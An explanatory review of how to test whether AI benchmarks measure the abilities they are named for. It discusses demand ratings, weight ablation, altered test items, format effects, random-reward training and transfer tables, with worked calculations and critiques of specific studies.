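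GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale. These ratings can provide evidence against a benchmark's label before any model takes the test. A benchmark lacks specificity if its items demand a lot besides the named ability, and it lacks sensitivity if they cover only a narrow range of demand for that ability. The Civil Service Examination benchmark lacks specificity because it is labelled a test of logical reasoning, but its items also make considerable demands on most other scales, except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. Three benchmarks for reasoning about time (TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA) lack sensitivity because their items hardly vary in how much of this reasoning they require.

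Even when benchmarks require the ability named on their label, they can differ greatly in how much of it they require. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version of this research published in *Nature*, reports that the same model can score above 90 per cent on an undemanding "reasoning" test and below 15 per cent on a demanding one. By contrast, most of the 20 benchmarks don't require theory of mind at all.

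Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to estimate a model's abilities. For each scale, they fit a curve like the one from item response theory, with the demand rating d in place of an estimated difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(d − a)))

Here s is the steepness of the curve and a is the ability, which is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science. If s were 1, it would succeed on 79 per cent of items at level 3 and 33 per cent at level 5. Its accuracy on the items used to fit this curve was 62 per cent. Adding many copies of the level-5 items would push that accuracy below 40 per cent, but the ability would stay at 4.3. Adding another model to the study would not change the ability estimate either, though it can change a factor score.

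The weak point is how they choose the items for each curve. Few items make only one demand, so for level 3 of mind modelling they use items rated 3 on that scale and no higher on any other. An item also rated 3 for logical reasoning counts towards both curves, so a model that fails it because of the logic also gets a lower estimate for mind modelling.

The same rule can make a curve fall even if its scale is irrelevant. Suppose a model solves every item with a logic rating up to 3 and none above, whatever the item's rating for mind modelling. Suppose also that logic ratings from 0 to 5 are equally common at every level of mind modelling. At level 3 of mind modelling, the rule admits only items with logic ratings from 0 to 3, and the model solves them all. At level 5, it admits items with all six logic ratings, and the model solves 67 per cent of them. A falling curve therefore isn't enough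 to show that the model's success depends on the scale. To show that, researchers would have to compare items that differ on that scale and match on the rest.

#### Do the ratings predict success?

Zhou and colleagues' best evidence is that the ratings help predict which new items a model will get right. For each of 15 models, from OpenAI's early Babbage to o1, they trained a simple statistical program on each item's 19 numbers and the model's past results. They compared it with a similar program that used word embeddings (numbers that represent the words in a question) and with a small language model trained to predict success from the full text. The table shows the average AUC, where guessing would score 0.5.

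| Basis of the prediction | New items from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model reading the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The ratings had their largest advantage over the language model on unfamiliar benchmarks, which suggests that they capture something general about difficulty. On those benchmarks, they predicted the reasoning models' results less well, with an AUC of 0.71 for o1 compared with 0.83 for GPT-4o. Microsoft reports about 88 per cent accuracy for predictions about GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. For comparison, always predicting success for GPT-4o would have been 71 per cent accurate, because it answered that share of the items correctly in the first version of the study.

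However, a few good measures of how hard an item is can predict well whatever they are called, so successful prediction does not validate the names of the scales. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predict nearly as well as the full set. Ratings on different scales also tend to rise together, and the scale for learning and abstraction correlates above .8 with two others.

#### What raters can't see

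To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 cases themselves, with three people rating each case, and met to settle their larger disagreements. On an index where .7 counts as good agreement, the researchers' agreement with one another was .83 before the meeting, and their consensus's agreement with GPT-4o was .86. The rubrics are evidently clear enough for people and a language model to apply them similarly. But all the raters used the same descriptions of the abilities, so any mistake in those descriptions would affect all their ratings.

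One of the paper's examples suggests such a mistake. Zhou and colleagues say that the classic version of Anna's story, in which Sally looks for her marble, may be level 4 for mind modelling. By their rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an item at level l, which for level 4 is one in a thousand. But most schoolchildren can say where Sally will look. Either the story belongs several levels lower, or the rule doesn't hold for this scale.

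Rating items one by one also can't detect a pattern that runs through a benchmark. If the right answer in all 200 of Anna's stories is the first place mentioned, each story still seems to require an understanding of beliefs when read alone. The rating for guessing is supposed to cover obvious cues, but a rater can see this one only by comparing many stories. Other researchers may repeat such errors when they reuse the scales. *Scales++* (2025), a method for choosing small subsets of benchmarks, reuses 16 of the scales and again has GPT-4o do the rating.

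Demand ratings are therefore a good first check on the grouping claim, because they show whether tasks with the same label appear to require the same things. They are better for refuting the naming claim than for confirming it. If a benchmark's items don't need theory of mind, the benchmark can't measure it. But even when the items seem to need it, a model may be able to answer them through a shortcut.

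### Disabling an ability inside a model

Borsboom's causal account of validity calls for a different test: weaken an ability in one model and see whether the right scores drop. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, attempt this with ten abilities based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, including deductive, quantitative and temporal reasoning. For each ability, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 2,000 four-option questions. Kim and colleagues then looked for the weights that matter most for those questions by computing an importance score for every weight θ:

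I(θ) = |∂L/∂θ · θ|

Here L is the model's loss, a measure of its error on the questions for one ability, and the gradient ∂L/∂θ is how fast the loss changes as the weight θ changes. Multiplying the gradient by the weight gives an estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, while a weight of 2 with a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.02. The estimate is accurate for small changes to a single weight, but less accurate when someone removes millions of weights together.

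The next step is to set the top 1.024 per cent of the weights in the model's MLP layers to zero. These layers process each token separately, and Kim and colleagues leave the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, intact. They tried shares from 0.001 to 4.096 per cent and kept the smallest that had a clear effect specific to each ability. The damaged model then takes ten ordinary benchmarks, and the loss on each gives the Ability Impact Score (AIS):

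AIS = (P − Pₐ) / (P − P꜀)

P is the original model's accuracy, Pₐ is its accuracy after the removal, and P꜀ is the accuracy expected from random guessing. If accuracy falls from 65 to 55 per cent on a four-option test, the AIS is 10/40, or .25. A negative score means the model was more accurate without the removed weights.

Kim and colleagues profiled three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The table shows some of Llama's results on three benchmarks, one for school mathematics and two for logic.

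| Ability removed | GSM8K | LogiQA | BIG-bench Logical Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive reasoning | .075 | .019 | .068 |
| Quantitative reasoning | .060 | −.003 | .069 |
| Commonsense and causal reasoning | .058 | .033 | .044 |
| Temporal reasoning | .044 | .033 | .046 |
| Long-term knowledge | .091 | −.010 | .047 |

Taken at face value, these profiles count against the labels. The mathematics benchmark depends most on stored knowledge, and quantitative reasoning ties for sixth among the ten abilities. Deduction ranks second on Logical Deduction but fifth on LogiQA, although both are supposed to test logic. LogiQA is also the source of the Civil Service Examination items that Zhou and colleagues examined. Both methods suggest that LogiQA tests more than logic, but they differ on what else it tests. The ratings imply that it requires nearly every ability, while in the ablation, knowledge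 and quantitative reasoning play no role.

#### Why the profiles are hard to trust

The differences between abilities are small enough that a few questions could reverse their order. If a model scores 45 per cent on LogiQA, where guessing would score 25, an AIS of .033 is a loss of 0.7 percentage points and an AIS of .019 is a loss of 0.4.

The published numbers also conflict. Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open, a test of factual questions without answer options, falls from 17.9 to 12.0 per cent when it loses the weights for contextual recall. The formula gives an AIS of .33 for that drop, but the paper's full table gives .088. On GSM8K, the same calculation gives .049 and the table gives .072. In both cases recall still matters more than quantitative reasoning, so the ranking may be right even if the AIS values are wrong.

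Removing weights can damage several functions at once, which is a more basic problem. On MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, each of the ten removals lowers the score by between .092 and .132. Kim and colleagues infer that programming draws on nearly all the abilities. But a program usually fails if it contains one wrong symbol, so general damage to the model would also produce similar drops across all ten removals. In one of their examples, a woman works eight hours a day for five days and walks for five minutes in each hour. The intact model correctly answers that she walks for 200 minutes. A damaged model multiplies the 480 minutes in her working day by five, then by five again, and answers 12,000. It could have reasoned wrongly about the quantities or misread the words "every hour".

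All ten sets of questions are also four-option multiple choice and written by o4-mini, so weights that help a model with that format and style would score as important for every ability, which is a method effect inside the model. The natural control is to zero an equal number of random weights, or weights that matter for multiple-choice questions in general, and see how much less the scores fall. Kim and colleagues validate their method in two other ways. They show that removing attention weights as well does far more damage, cutting GSM8K accuracy from 77 per cent to about 10, and they asked ten volunteers, mostly postgraduates, to match questions to abilities, which the volunteers did correctly 92 per cent of the time. But recognising an item that begins "Light : Dark" as an analogy is easy, and doing so doesn't show which weights the model uses to solve it.

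Kim and colleagues report that the three models have broadly similar profiles, with an average similarity of .64 on an index from 0 to 1. But the index can be high even when profiles differ greatly. If one model relies on deduction for three quarters of a benchmark and on recall for the rest, and another relies on them in the reverse proportion, the published formula, with logarithms to base 2, gives a similarity of .81. An average of .64 is therefore little evidence that the models solve the benchmarks in the same way.

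Ablation can in principle test whether two reasoning benchmarks suffer from the same removal (the grouping claim) and whether removing reasoning is what hurts them (the naming claim), but only if each removal is specific to one ability. The most direct check would be to test each damaged model on all ten sets of questions. If the removals are specific, removing the deduction weights should hurt performance on deduction questions much more than on analogies. Until someone shows this, it is safer to read the profiles as showing overlapping damage.

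### Changing what should not matter

Researchers can also change the test instead of the model. If a benchmark measures mathematical reasoning, a model should still answer correctly after changes that are irrelevant to the mathematics. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K into templates in which names and numbers can vary, and generated 50 versions of each. They gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models, mostly open ones with 2 to 27 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview.

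Scores varied between sets of 100 problems by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Scores stayed close to those on the original problems when only the names changed, and fell further when the numbers changed. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was towards the high end of the model's scores on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The original problems may have got into the training data, and the models may match problems to similar ones they have seen instead of reasoning formally.

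We would expect some of this variation by chance. If a model had an 80 per cent chance of solving any given problem, its score on a set of 100 would have a standard deviation of 4 points, and its best and worst scores across 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* calls for confidence intervals and hypothesis tests in this kind of research, especially on loosely defined topics such as reasoning. A three-point drop for one model on 100 problems means little. A drop across most models is harder to dismiss, but they all answered the same 100 original problems, so a few unusually easy ones could have raised many of the models' original scores together.

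A real drop in score can also have several causes. New numbers may make the arithmetic harder, and a model that sets up a problem correctly can still get the multiplication wrong. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the numbers close to the original ranges to limit this. The model may also have memorised the original problems, in which case the original score was too high, but the score on the new versions may fairly measure what the model can do. Neither cause implies that the model can't reason.

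Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, so an hour costs $31. One longer version adds a cheaper rate after 25 minutes, and the next adds a discount as well. Accuracy fell with every addition, but extra steps make a problem harder for people too. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would get all four steps of a problem right 81 per cent of the time, and all six steps of a longer one 74 per cent. The added steps change what the task requires, so the drop is weak evidence about the label.

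#### The five small kiwis

The most striking results came from adding a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65 per cent for Phi-3-mini. Showing Llama3-8B eight solved versions of the same problem that lacked the extra clause didn't help.

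Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn phrases into operations without understanding what they mean. A model might do this if it learned from school problems in which every number matters. But a reader who knows such problems might also assume that the writer mentioned the small kiwis for a reason, and guess that they should be left out of the total. In that case, the model would have misjudged the writer's intention but made no mathematical mistake.

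Newer results support the second explanation, at least for the strongest models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested frontier models from 2026 on 1,000 questions from the 100 templates. It computed its intervals by resampling whole templates, since the ten versions of each problem aren't independent. The models handled clearly irrelevant extra clauses well, and the remaining failures occurred where the clause was ambiguous. The post describes the benchmark as saturated and adds that this shows robust elementary arithmetic, not that models "truly reason". The 2024 conclusion may still be right about the small models of that time, but it doesn't hold for current frontier models on problems of this kind.

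#### When the shortcut predicts the wrong answer

An altered item is more informative if the suspected shortcut leads to a specific wrong answer, as it does in the version of Anna's story with the window and in other altered false-belief stories. A correct answer to one of these stories rules out the habit of naming the first place, whereas a failure on a reworded problem could have many causes.

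Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, applied the idea to the claim that language models only reproduce superficial patterns in text. They described fictional languages to models in plain English, without any sample output. The rules combine rare features with features that no known language has, so familiar word patterns often favour the wrong answer. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama, and Qwen with and without step-by-step thinking, collecting 50 outputs per model for each rule. At least one model clearly followed each rule, and most models followed most of the rules. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

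These are initial results from part of a larger set of rules, and performance varied a lot between models. The results are good evidence against the narrow explanation the tasks were built to exclude. Zimmerman and colleagues don't claim that the models reason or understand as people do, and other shortcuts could remain. In general, altered items test the naming claim against one rival explanation at a time. They provide little evidence about the grouping claim unless researchers make the same change to many benchmarks and check whether scores fall together on those with the same label.

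#### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Researchers also have to decide which changes shouldn't matter, and that depends on how they define the ability. In the kiwi problem, Mirzadeh and colleagues treat subtracting the small kiwis as a failure to understand mathematics. Kim and colleagues would probably agree, since their quantitative reasoning questions deliberately include at least one irrelevant number. Zhou and colleagues, however, have a separate scale for identifying relevant information, which they classify under metacognition and critical thinking. By their definitions, a model that answers 185 may have good quantitative reasoning and poor metacognition. Further testing of the model can't settle which label the wrong answer counts against, so researchers have to state their definition before they alter the items.

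## How can an ability gain be told from a score gain?

Demand ratings, ablation and altered items all examine a model as it is. To test the training claim, researchers have to compare the same model before and after training and explain the difference. For a single test, we can write the change in score as a sum:

change in score = a + g + f + s + error

Here a is the part of the score gain due to the labelled ability, and g is the part due to general competence, such as reading every question more carefully. Better handling of the format gives f, and skill at one dataset gives s, including memorised answers and shortcuts that work only there. The error covers luck in the choice of items and in the training run. One test gives only one number, which isn't enough to work out all five parts.

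### Four tests for one training run

A developer who trains a model on multiple-choice stories like Anna's could give it four tests before and after training. Test A has new stories from the training dataset. Test B is also labelled theory of mind, but it comes from another source and asks for free answers about what people in a conversation believe. Test C is multiple-choice arithmetic, and test D is arithmetic with free answers. These tests form Campbell and Fiske's grid of traits and methods, with gains in place of correlations.

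If the model gains 20 points on test A, each explanation predicts a different pattern on the other three:

| Only cause of the gain | Test A | Test B | Test C | Test D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| General competence | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Multiple-choice format | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Skill at the dataset | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Usually several causes act together. Leaving out the error, the gain on A is a + g + f + s, the gain on B is a + g, the gain on C is g + f, and the gain on D is g alone. It follows that

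a = B − D, f = C − D and s = A − B − C + D.

Suppose the gains are 20, 6, 11 and 4 points. General competence then accounts for 4 of the 20 points on test A, theory of mind for 2, the format for 7 and the dataset for 7. A developer who reported only test A would attribute all 20 points to theory of mind.

These estimates are noisier than the scores. If each test has 500 items and the model gets about half of them right, each gain has a standard error of about 3 points, treating the answers before and after training as independent. The standard error for theory of mind is about 4.5 points because that estimate is a difference between two gains, so an estimate of 2 points can't be distinguished from zero. Using the same items both times reduces the noise, but a convincing result still needs large tests or a large effect.

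The calculation also works only if the parts add up. A model might already understand false beliefs but be unable to show it on test A until it learns to pick an option. The gain on A would then exceed the sum of its parts, and we would attribute the surplus to the dataset. A fifth test with multiple-choice theory-of-mind items from another source would help. If scores on it rise as much as scores on test A, the surplus isn't skill at one dataset.

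The choice of the other label also matters. If tests C and D covered arithmetic, better reading of short stories would count as theory of mind, because it would raise scores on B but not on D. The same improvement would count as general competence if C and D contained questions about who was in the room and what they picked up. The most useful comparison label is therefore the nearest rival explanation. Even then, a is only what the theory-of-mind tests gained beyond the others, and calling that gain theory of mind still requires the naming claim.

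### Which controls follow from this?

The four tests can show what kind of gain a model made, but not which part of the training caused it, or whether the model needed training at all. For that, researchers need comparison runs. A reasonable set of controls would be:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Hold out whole datasets, not just items | Skill at one dataset |
| Cross the label with the format | Better handling of the format |
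| Give the untrained model a good prompt | A gain that needed no training |
| Reward the format alone | Learning where and how to write the answer |
| Reward answers at random | A gain that needed no information about which answers are right |
| Train several model families | A peculiarity of one family |

Holding out items at random isn't enough to tell an ability gain from a score gain. The held-out stories would come from the same template as the training stories, so a habit of naming the first place mentioned would work on both.

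A change in answer format can produce a large score gain even on questions unrelated to the training. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared published models before and after RLVR on mathematics, using multiple-choice tests from other fields. A program called an answer extractor finds the model's answer in its text. Asked for a runner's average speed, one model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" before RLVR. After RLVR, it put the letter B in a box, a typesetting command that many mathematics checkers search for. Both answers were right, but the first earned no point from an extractor that reads only the box.

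With that extractor, training raised the score on 500 science questions by 30.6 points. On the same outputs, the gain was 9.8 points with an extractor that also accepts answers stated in the text, and 1.0 with one from another public program. Across 46 comparisons on four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain fell from 22.5 to 4.0 points when Lyu read both models' answers by the same rules. Format accounted for 82 per cent of the reported gain, or 77 per cent when language models read the answers instead.

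The four-fifths share due to format can't be assumed for every published gain, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to tests whose makers don't use them. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained by another recipe, the share was about 2 per cent, with an interval from −19 to 20. The check is easy to run because it needs only the stored outputs and no new training. Both models here answered multiple-choice questions, so "format" covers more than the difference between multiple-choice and free answers.

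### Gains from random rewards

The random-reward control became prominent through Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba that specialises in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Shao and colleagues reported these gains:

| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
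|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most frequent answer | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the expected format | 13.8 |

Rewards unrelated to whether answers were right thus produced almost three quarters of the full gain, and a correct checker added only another 7.7 points. The same rewards often failed to help Llama3 and OLMo2, models from two other families, so a developer who had tested only Qwen could have mistaken almost any reward for a good one.

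Small differences between the rewards in the table mean little. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects post by one of the co-authors, reports an earlier version of the research in which the format reward gained 19.8 points and the random reward 15.8, an order that later reversed.

Some of the gain didn't require training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. Asking it to solve the problem in Python raised the score by 15.0 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that the untrained model did much better without the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a user's message. Much of its apparent gain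 from training only brought it up to the score it could already reach without the template.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with official scores. They argue that training should at least beat prompting alone. That seems a fair minimum for a claim about ability, because if adding a sentence to the prompt produces the same gain, the model could already do the task.

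### Why would a random reward help?

Random rewards favour right and wrong answers equally, but Shao and colleagues found a reason why the effects might not cancel out in GRPO, the variant of RLVR that compares each answer with the average for its group. GRPO limits how far one round of training can move the probability of a token. Once the probability has risen by, say, 20 per cent, further rewards for that token have no effect, but penalties still do.

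A token with a probability of .05 soon reaches its limit of .06, but a token with a probability of .85 has a limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it never loses a reward in this way. Over many rounds, random rewards can therefore strengthen what the model was already likely to write. Shao and colleagues call this clipping bias. They argue that it strengthened Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to write a solution as computer code without running it. The share of answers with such code rose from 65 to over 90 per cent, and the model was right more often when it wrote code.

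Wu and colleagues think that the random rewards brought out memorised answers instead. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, against 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, Qwen reproduced none. They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen on them. It improved steadily with correct rewards, made small and unstable gains at best with random rewards, and collapsed when rewarded for wrong answers.

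The memorisation result is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for this model. The arithmetic result is weaker evidence about why random rewards work. According to Wu and colleagues, clipping favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability, whether it has memorised the problem or can solve it easily. Their ten-step calculations were both new and hard, so new problems that the model already solves with confidence would better separate these two explanations. The post on Interconnects adds that Qwen stays accurate on familiar problems when someone changes the numbers, which suggests that it practised on near copies and isn't only recalling exact text.

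*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the supposed memorisation to particular layers of the network. But it assumes that any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards was leaked, which is much of what a test of memorisation would have to show.

Other results fit neither explanation well. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that clipping bias is too small to teach a model anything directly, although it does make the model's output less varied. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, and propose that strong models benefit because they produce few wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards helped Llama on two kinds of task even though Llama almost never wrote code. So writing code can't be the whole explanation, though it may be the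 right one for Qwen on MATH-500.

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, the question remains open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The review also notes that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest newer than the model. A gain that doesn't carry over to newer competition problems hardly counts as a gain in mathematical ability.

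The effect of a random reward varies, so one cannot simply subtract 21.4 points from other results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math improved with mathematical training prompts but hardly improved on MATH with prompts from ordinary chats. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a new kind of reward with a random one, using the same data and number of steps. The random run gained only 0.65 points, which could be chance, and the new reward did 4.0 points better than the random run. Such a comparison is informative because the two runs differ only in the reward, so each study needs its own random run.

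A gain from one of the other uninformative rewards may come from information that a random reward lacks. A format reward depends on what the model wrote, and a reward for incorrect answers also depends on the stored solution.

### Working-memory training in people

Psychologists faced the same problem when they trained people's working memory. Working memory and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, are closely related across people, so it was reasonable to hope that training working memory would also improve fluid intelligence.

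*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* summarises a meta-analysis of 87 training studies. Trained people outscored the control group by about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks like those they had practised, about 0.3 on other working-memory tests, and less than 0.1 on tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading comprehension and arithmetic. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average trained person would beat about 79 per cent of the control group on tasks like the practised ones, about 62 per cent on other working-memory tests, and no more than 54 per cent on the rest.

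*Working memory training in healthy young adults* reports a randomised trial of people aged 18 to 40. One group trained online for six weeks on working memory, another trained for the same period on processing speed, and a third did no training. Both training groups got better at their own tasks. Scores on several intelligence tests also rose, but by similar amounts in all three groups, probably because everyone had taken the tests before. Without the other two groups, the researchers could have mistaken this rise for transfer from working-memory training.

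Far transfer remains disputed. The trial protocol *Working memory and processing speed training in schizophrenia* cites several studies that found gains in fluid intelligence, and suggests that adaptive training, which gets harder as people improve, may explain those gains. *Cognitive Training*, a review of the field, finds no convincing evidence of far transfer from commercial brain-training games and similar programmes.

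Part of the dispute is about control groups. A passive control group does nothing between the tests, whereas an active one does other training to account for the effects of effort and expectation. *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects* attributes much of the inconsistency between studies to the type of control group. Au and colleagues, however, compared the two types across many studies and found no meaningful difference, but the *Cognitive Training* review rejects this conclusion on statistical grounds. The evidence for transfer to similar tasks is less disputed, although the randomised trial found no convincing transfer even to other working-memory tests.

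Language models may transfer more or less than people do. People in these studies often trained for only about ten hours, while a developer can change a model's weights over thousands of updates. But the human research shows that two abilities can be closely correlated across test-takers even though training one does little for the other. It also supports using an active control, which in some studies is a group that practises the same tasks at a fixed difficulty, so that the groups differ only in the feature being tested. For a model, a similar control is a training run with the same prompts but random rewards.

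*The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* warns that improvement on a single transfer test may be specific to that test and not reflect a gain in the ability behind it, and the same warning applies to benchmarks.

### Can office work teach software engineering?

A recent claim about a much larger model shows how these controls work in practice. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion parameters, on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. The model had to work through documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web pages, often over 30 or 40 rounds of tool use. All four researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in showing that such tasks are useful outside their own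 field.

The model first learned to imitate 3,000 successful runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, on these tasks. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the share of a task's criteria that it met. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved at the first attempt.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out office tasks | 10.0 | 27.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2 | 31.8 |
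| BFCL-V4 (calling functions correctly) | 55.7 | 59.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing problems in real code) | 20.5 | 26.3 |

Ritchie and colleagues attribute the 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro to an ability they call goal-directed execution. It consists of choosing the right immediate goal, keeping track of relevant facts, remembering the larger aim and checking the result.

The gain is probably not luck in the choice of test items. The trained model solved 77 software tasks that the original had failed. If the score covers all 731 tasks in their analysis, a net gain of 5.8 points is about 42 tasks, so the trained model must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved. A split of 77 to 35 would be very unlikely if gains and losses were equally likely. But they did only one training run, and this calculation can't show whether a second would give the same result. Their counts for the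 office tasks also don't quite fit together. They analyse 12 held-out tasks that only the trained model solved, but 27.5 per cent of 40 is 11.

They held out whole datasets and used no feedback from the external benchmarks to choose settings or versions of the model, so skill at one dataset is an unlikely explanation for the software result. However, they didn't vary the proposed ability and the task format independently. Like the office tasks, SWE-Bench Pro requires a long series of tool calls, so better handling of tools would help on both. To separate the proposed ability from tool handling, they would need long tasks without tools and short tasks with them. BFCL-V4 comes closest to a set of short tasks with tools, and the gain there could reflect better tool use or general competence.

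Ritchie and colleagues report no run with random rewards or a reward for format alone, and they trained no other model family. They also give no score for the model after the imitation stage, so they can't rule out that it picked up better working habits by copying Kimi and that the office tasks used in reinforcement learning contributed little.

The trained model ran a formal test of its code in 73.3 per cent of software tasks, up from 37.5 per cent before training, and it added about a quarter as many lines as the original model. An easy baseline to add would be the original model, prompted to run the project's tests and keep its changes small. Its score would show how much of the 5.8-point gain prompting alone recovers.

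The researchers' main evidence for goal-directed execution is a comparison of 103 pairs of runs. In one pair, the models had to calculate how often clicks on a homepage led to store visits. The original model divided clicks by visits, noticed that some rates exceeded 100 per cent, and carried on. The trained model divided visits by clicks. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, looked for the point where each failed run went wrong, and the researchers checked its reports before using any case as an example.

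In every pair, the original model failed and the trained one succeeded, so almost any difference between them would look like an improvement. The researchers also developed their four categories from the same cases. A fairer check would include the 35 or so software tasks that only the trained model failed, and the reviewer wouldn't know which model produced each run. If the trained model lost track of its goals as often in those tasks as the original did in the others, the explanation would be much weaker.

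Ritchie and colleagues call the causal link between long tasks and the software gain a hypothesis. They didn't vary the task features they think matter, or compare office tasks with an equal amount of training on software. They also accept that changes in exploration, persistence, instruction following or tool use could explain part of the gain. They did show that this training made one model better at several kinds of long, tool-based work, including a kind it hadn't practised. "Goal-directed execution" would be a better-supported name for that improvement if the model also gained more on long tasks without tools than on short tasks with them.

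## Does reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks produce general reasoning?

If "reasoning" names an ability that many tasks share, a model trained on one kind of reasoning task should also improve at other kinds. Researchers can check this with a transfer table, which they make by training a separate copy of a model on each category of task and testing every copy on every category. A copy that improves in the category it trained on may only have become better at those tasks, so its results in the other categories are more informative.

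### Reasoning Gym's transfer table

In May 2025, Stojanovski and colleagues published such a table for Reasoning Gym, their library of puzzle generators. They used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on one category at a time. The table shows the model's accuracy before training and the change in percentage points after training on each category. A dash means they give no result for that combination.

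| Test category | Before (%) | Algebra training | Algorithms training | Logic training | Games training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | +29.1 | – | +21.8 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | +7.2 | – | +2.9 | – |
| ARC | 6.5 | −2.3 | – | – | −2.2 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | +16.6 | +15.6 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | +13.3 | +13.1 |
| Games | 8.4 | +0.8 | – | −0.8 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | +22.3 | – | +6.0 |
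| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | +9.1 | +2.7 |

Thirteen of the 16 results are gains, which Stojanovski and colleagues take as strong evidence that RLVR develops reasoning that transfers well beyond the training domain. But the table doesn't include results for models tested on their own category, so we can't tell whether algebra training helps with algebra more than algorithms training does. We would need to know that to say that the labels mark separate abilities. A second experiment tested models on one unseen task from their own category. The algebra model gained 11.7 points and the cognition model only 2.0, but these figures aren't comparable with the table's because each comes from 50 problems of a single type.

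The gains across labels could also come from learning the answer format. During training, a correct answer earned a reward of 1.0 and proper formatting earned another 0.2. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the sharp early rise in reward to formatting. The table counts only correct answers, but a correct answer would be marked wrong if the checker couldn't find it in the output. The geometry score before training, 0.8 per cent, looks suspiciously low for a model that solves 48.5 per cent of the competition problems in MATH.

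If format or general competence caused the gains, the score on a given test should rise by about the same amount whatever the model practised. The cognition and arithmetic scores fit this pattern. Cognition rose 13.3 points after logic training and 13.1 after games training, and arithmetic rose 16.6 and 15.6. Geometry doesn't fit, because it rose 22.3 points after algorithms training but only 6.0 after games training. Either the model learned something useful for geometry from the algorithm puzzles, or it learned the format more thoroughly from them.

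Tests from outside Reasoning Gym suggest that some of the gain may come from better formatting. After training on algebra, arithmetic and geometry together, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, where the prompt had no worked examples, but only 0.5 on GSM8K, where it had eight. Worked examples show a model how to lay out its answer, so a gain from better formatting should disappear when the prompt includes them. GSM8K also left less room for improvement, since the model already scored 76.2 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B gained 1.1 and 0.5 points after similar training, which could be chance. Qwen models have also improved at mathematics after training with random rewards, so a large gain in Qwen alone is weak evidence of better reasoning.

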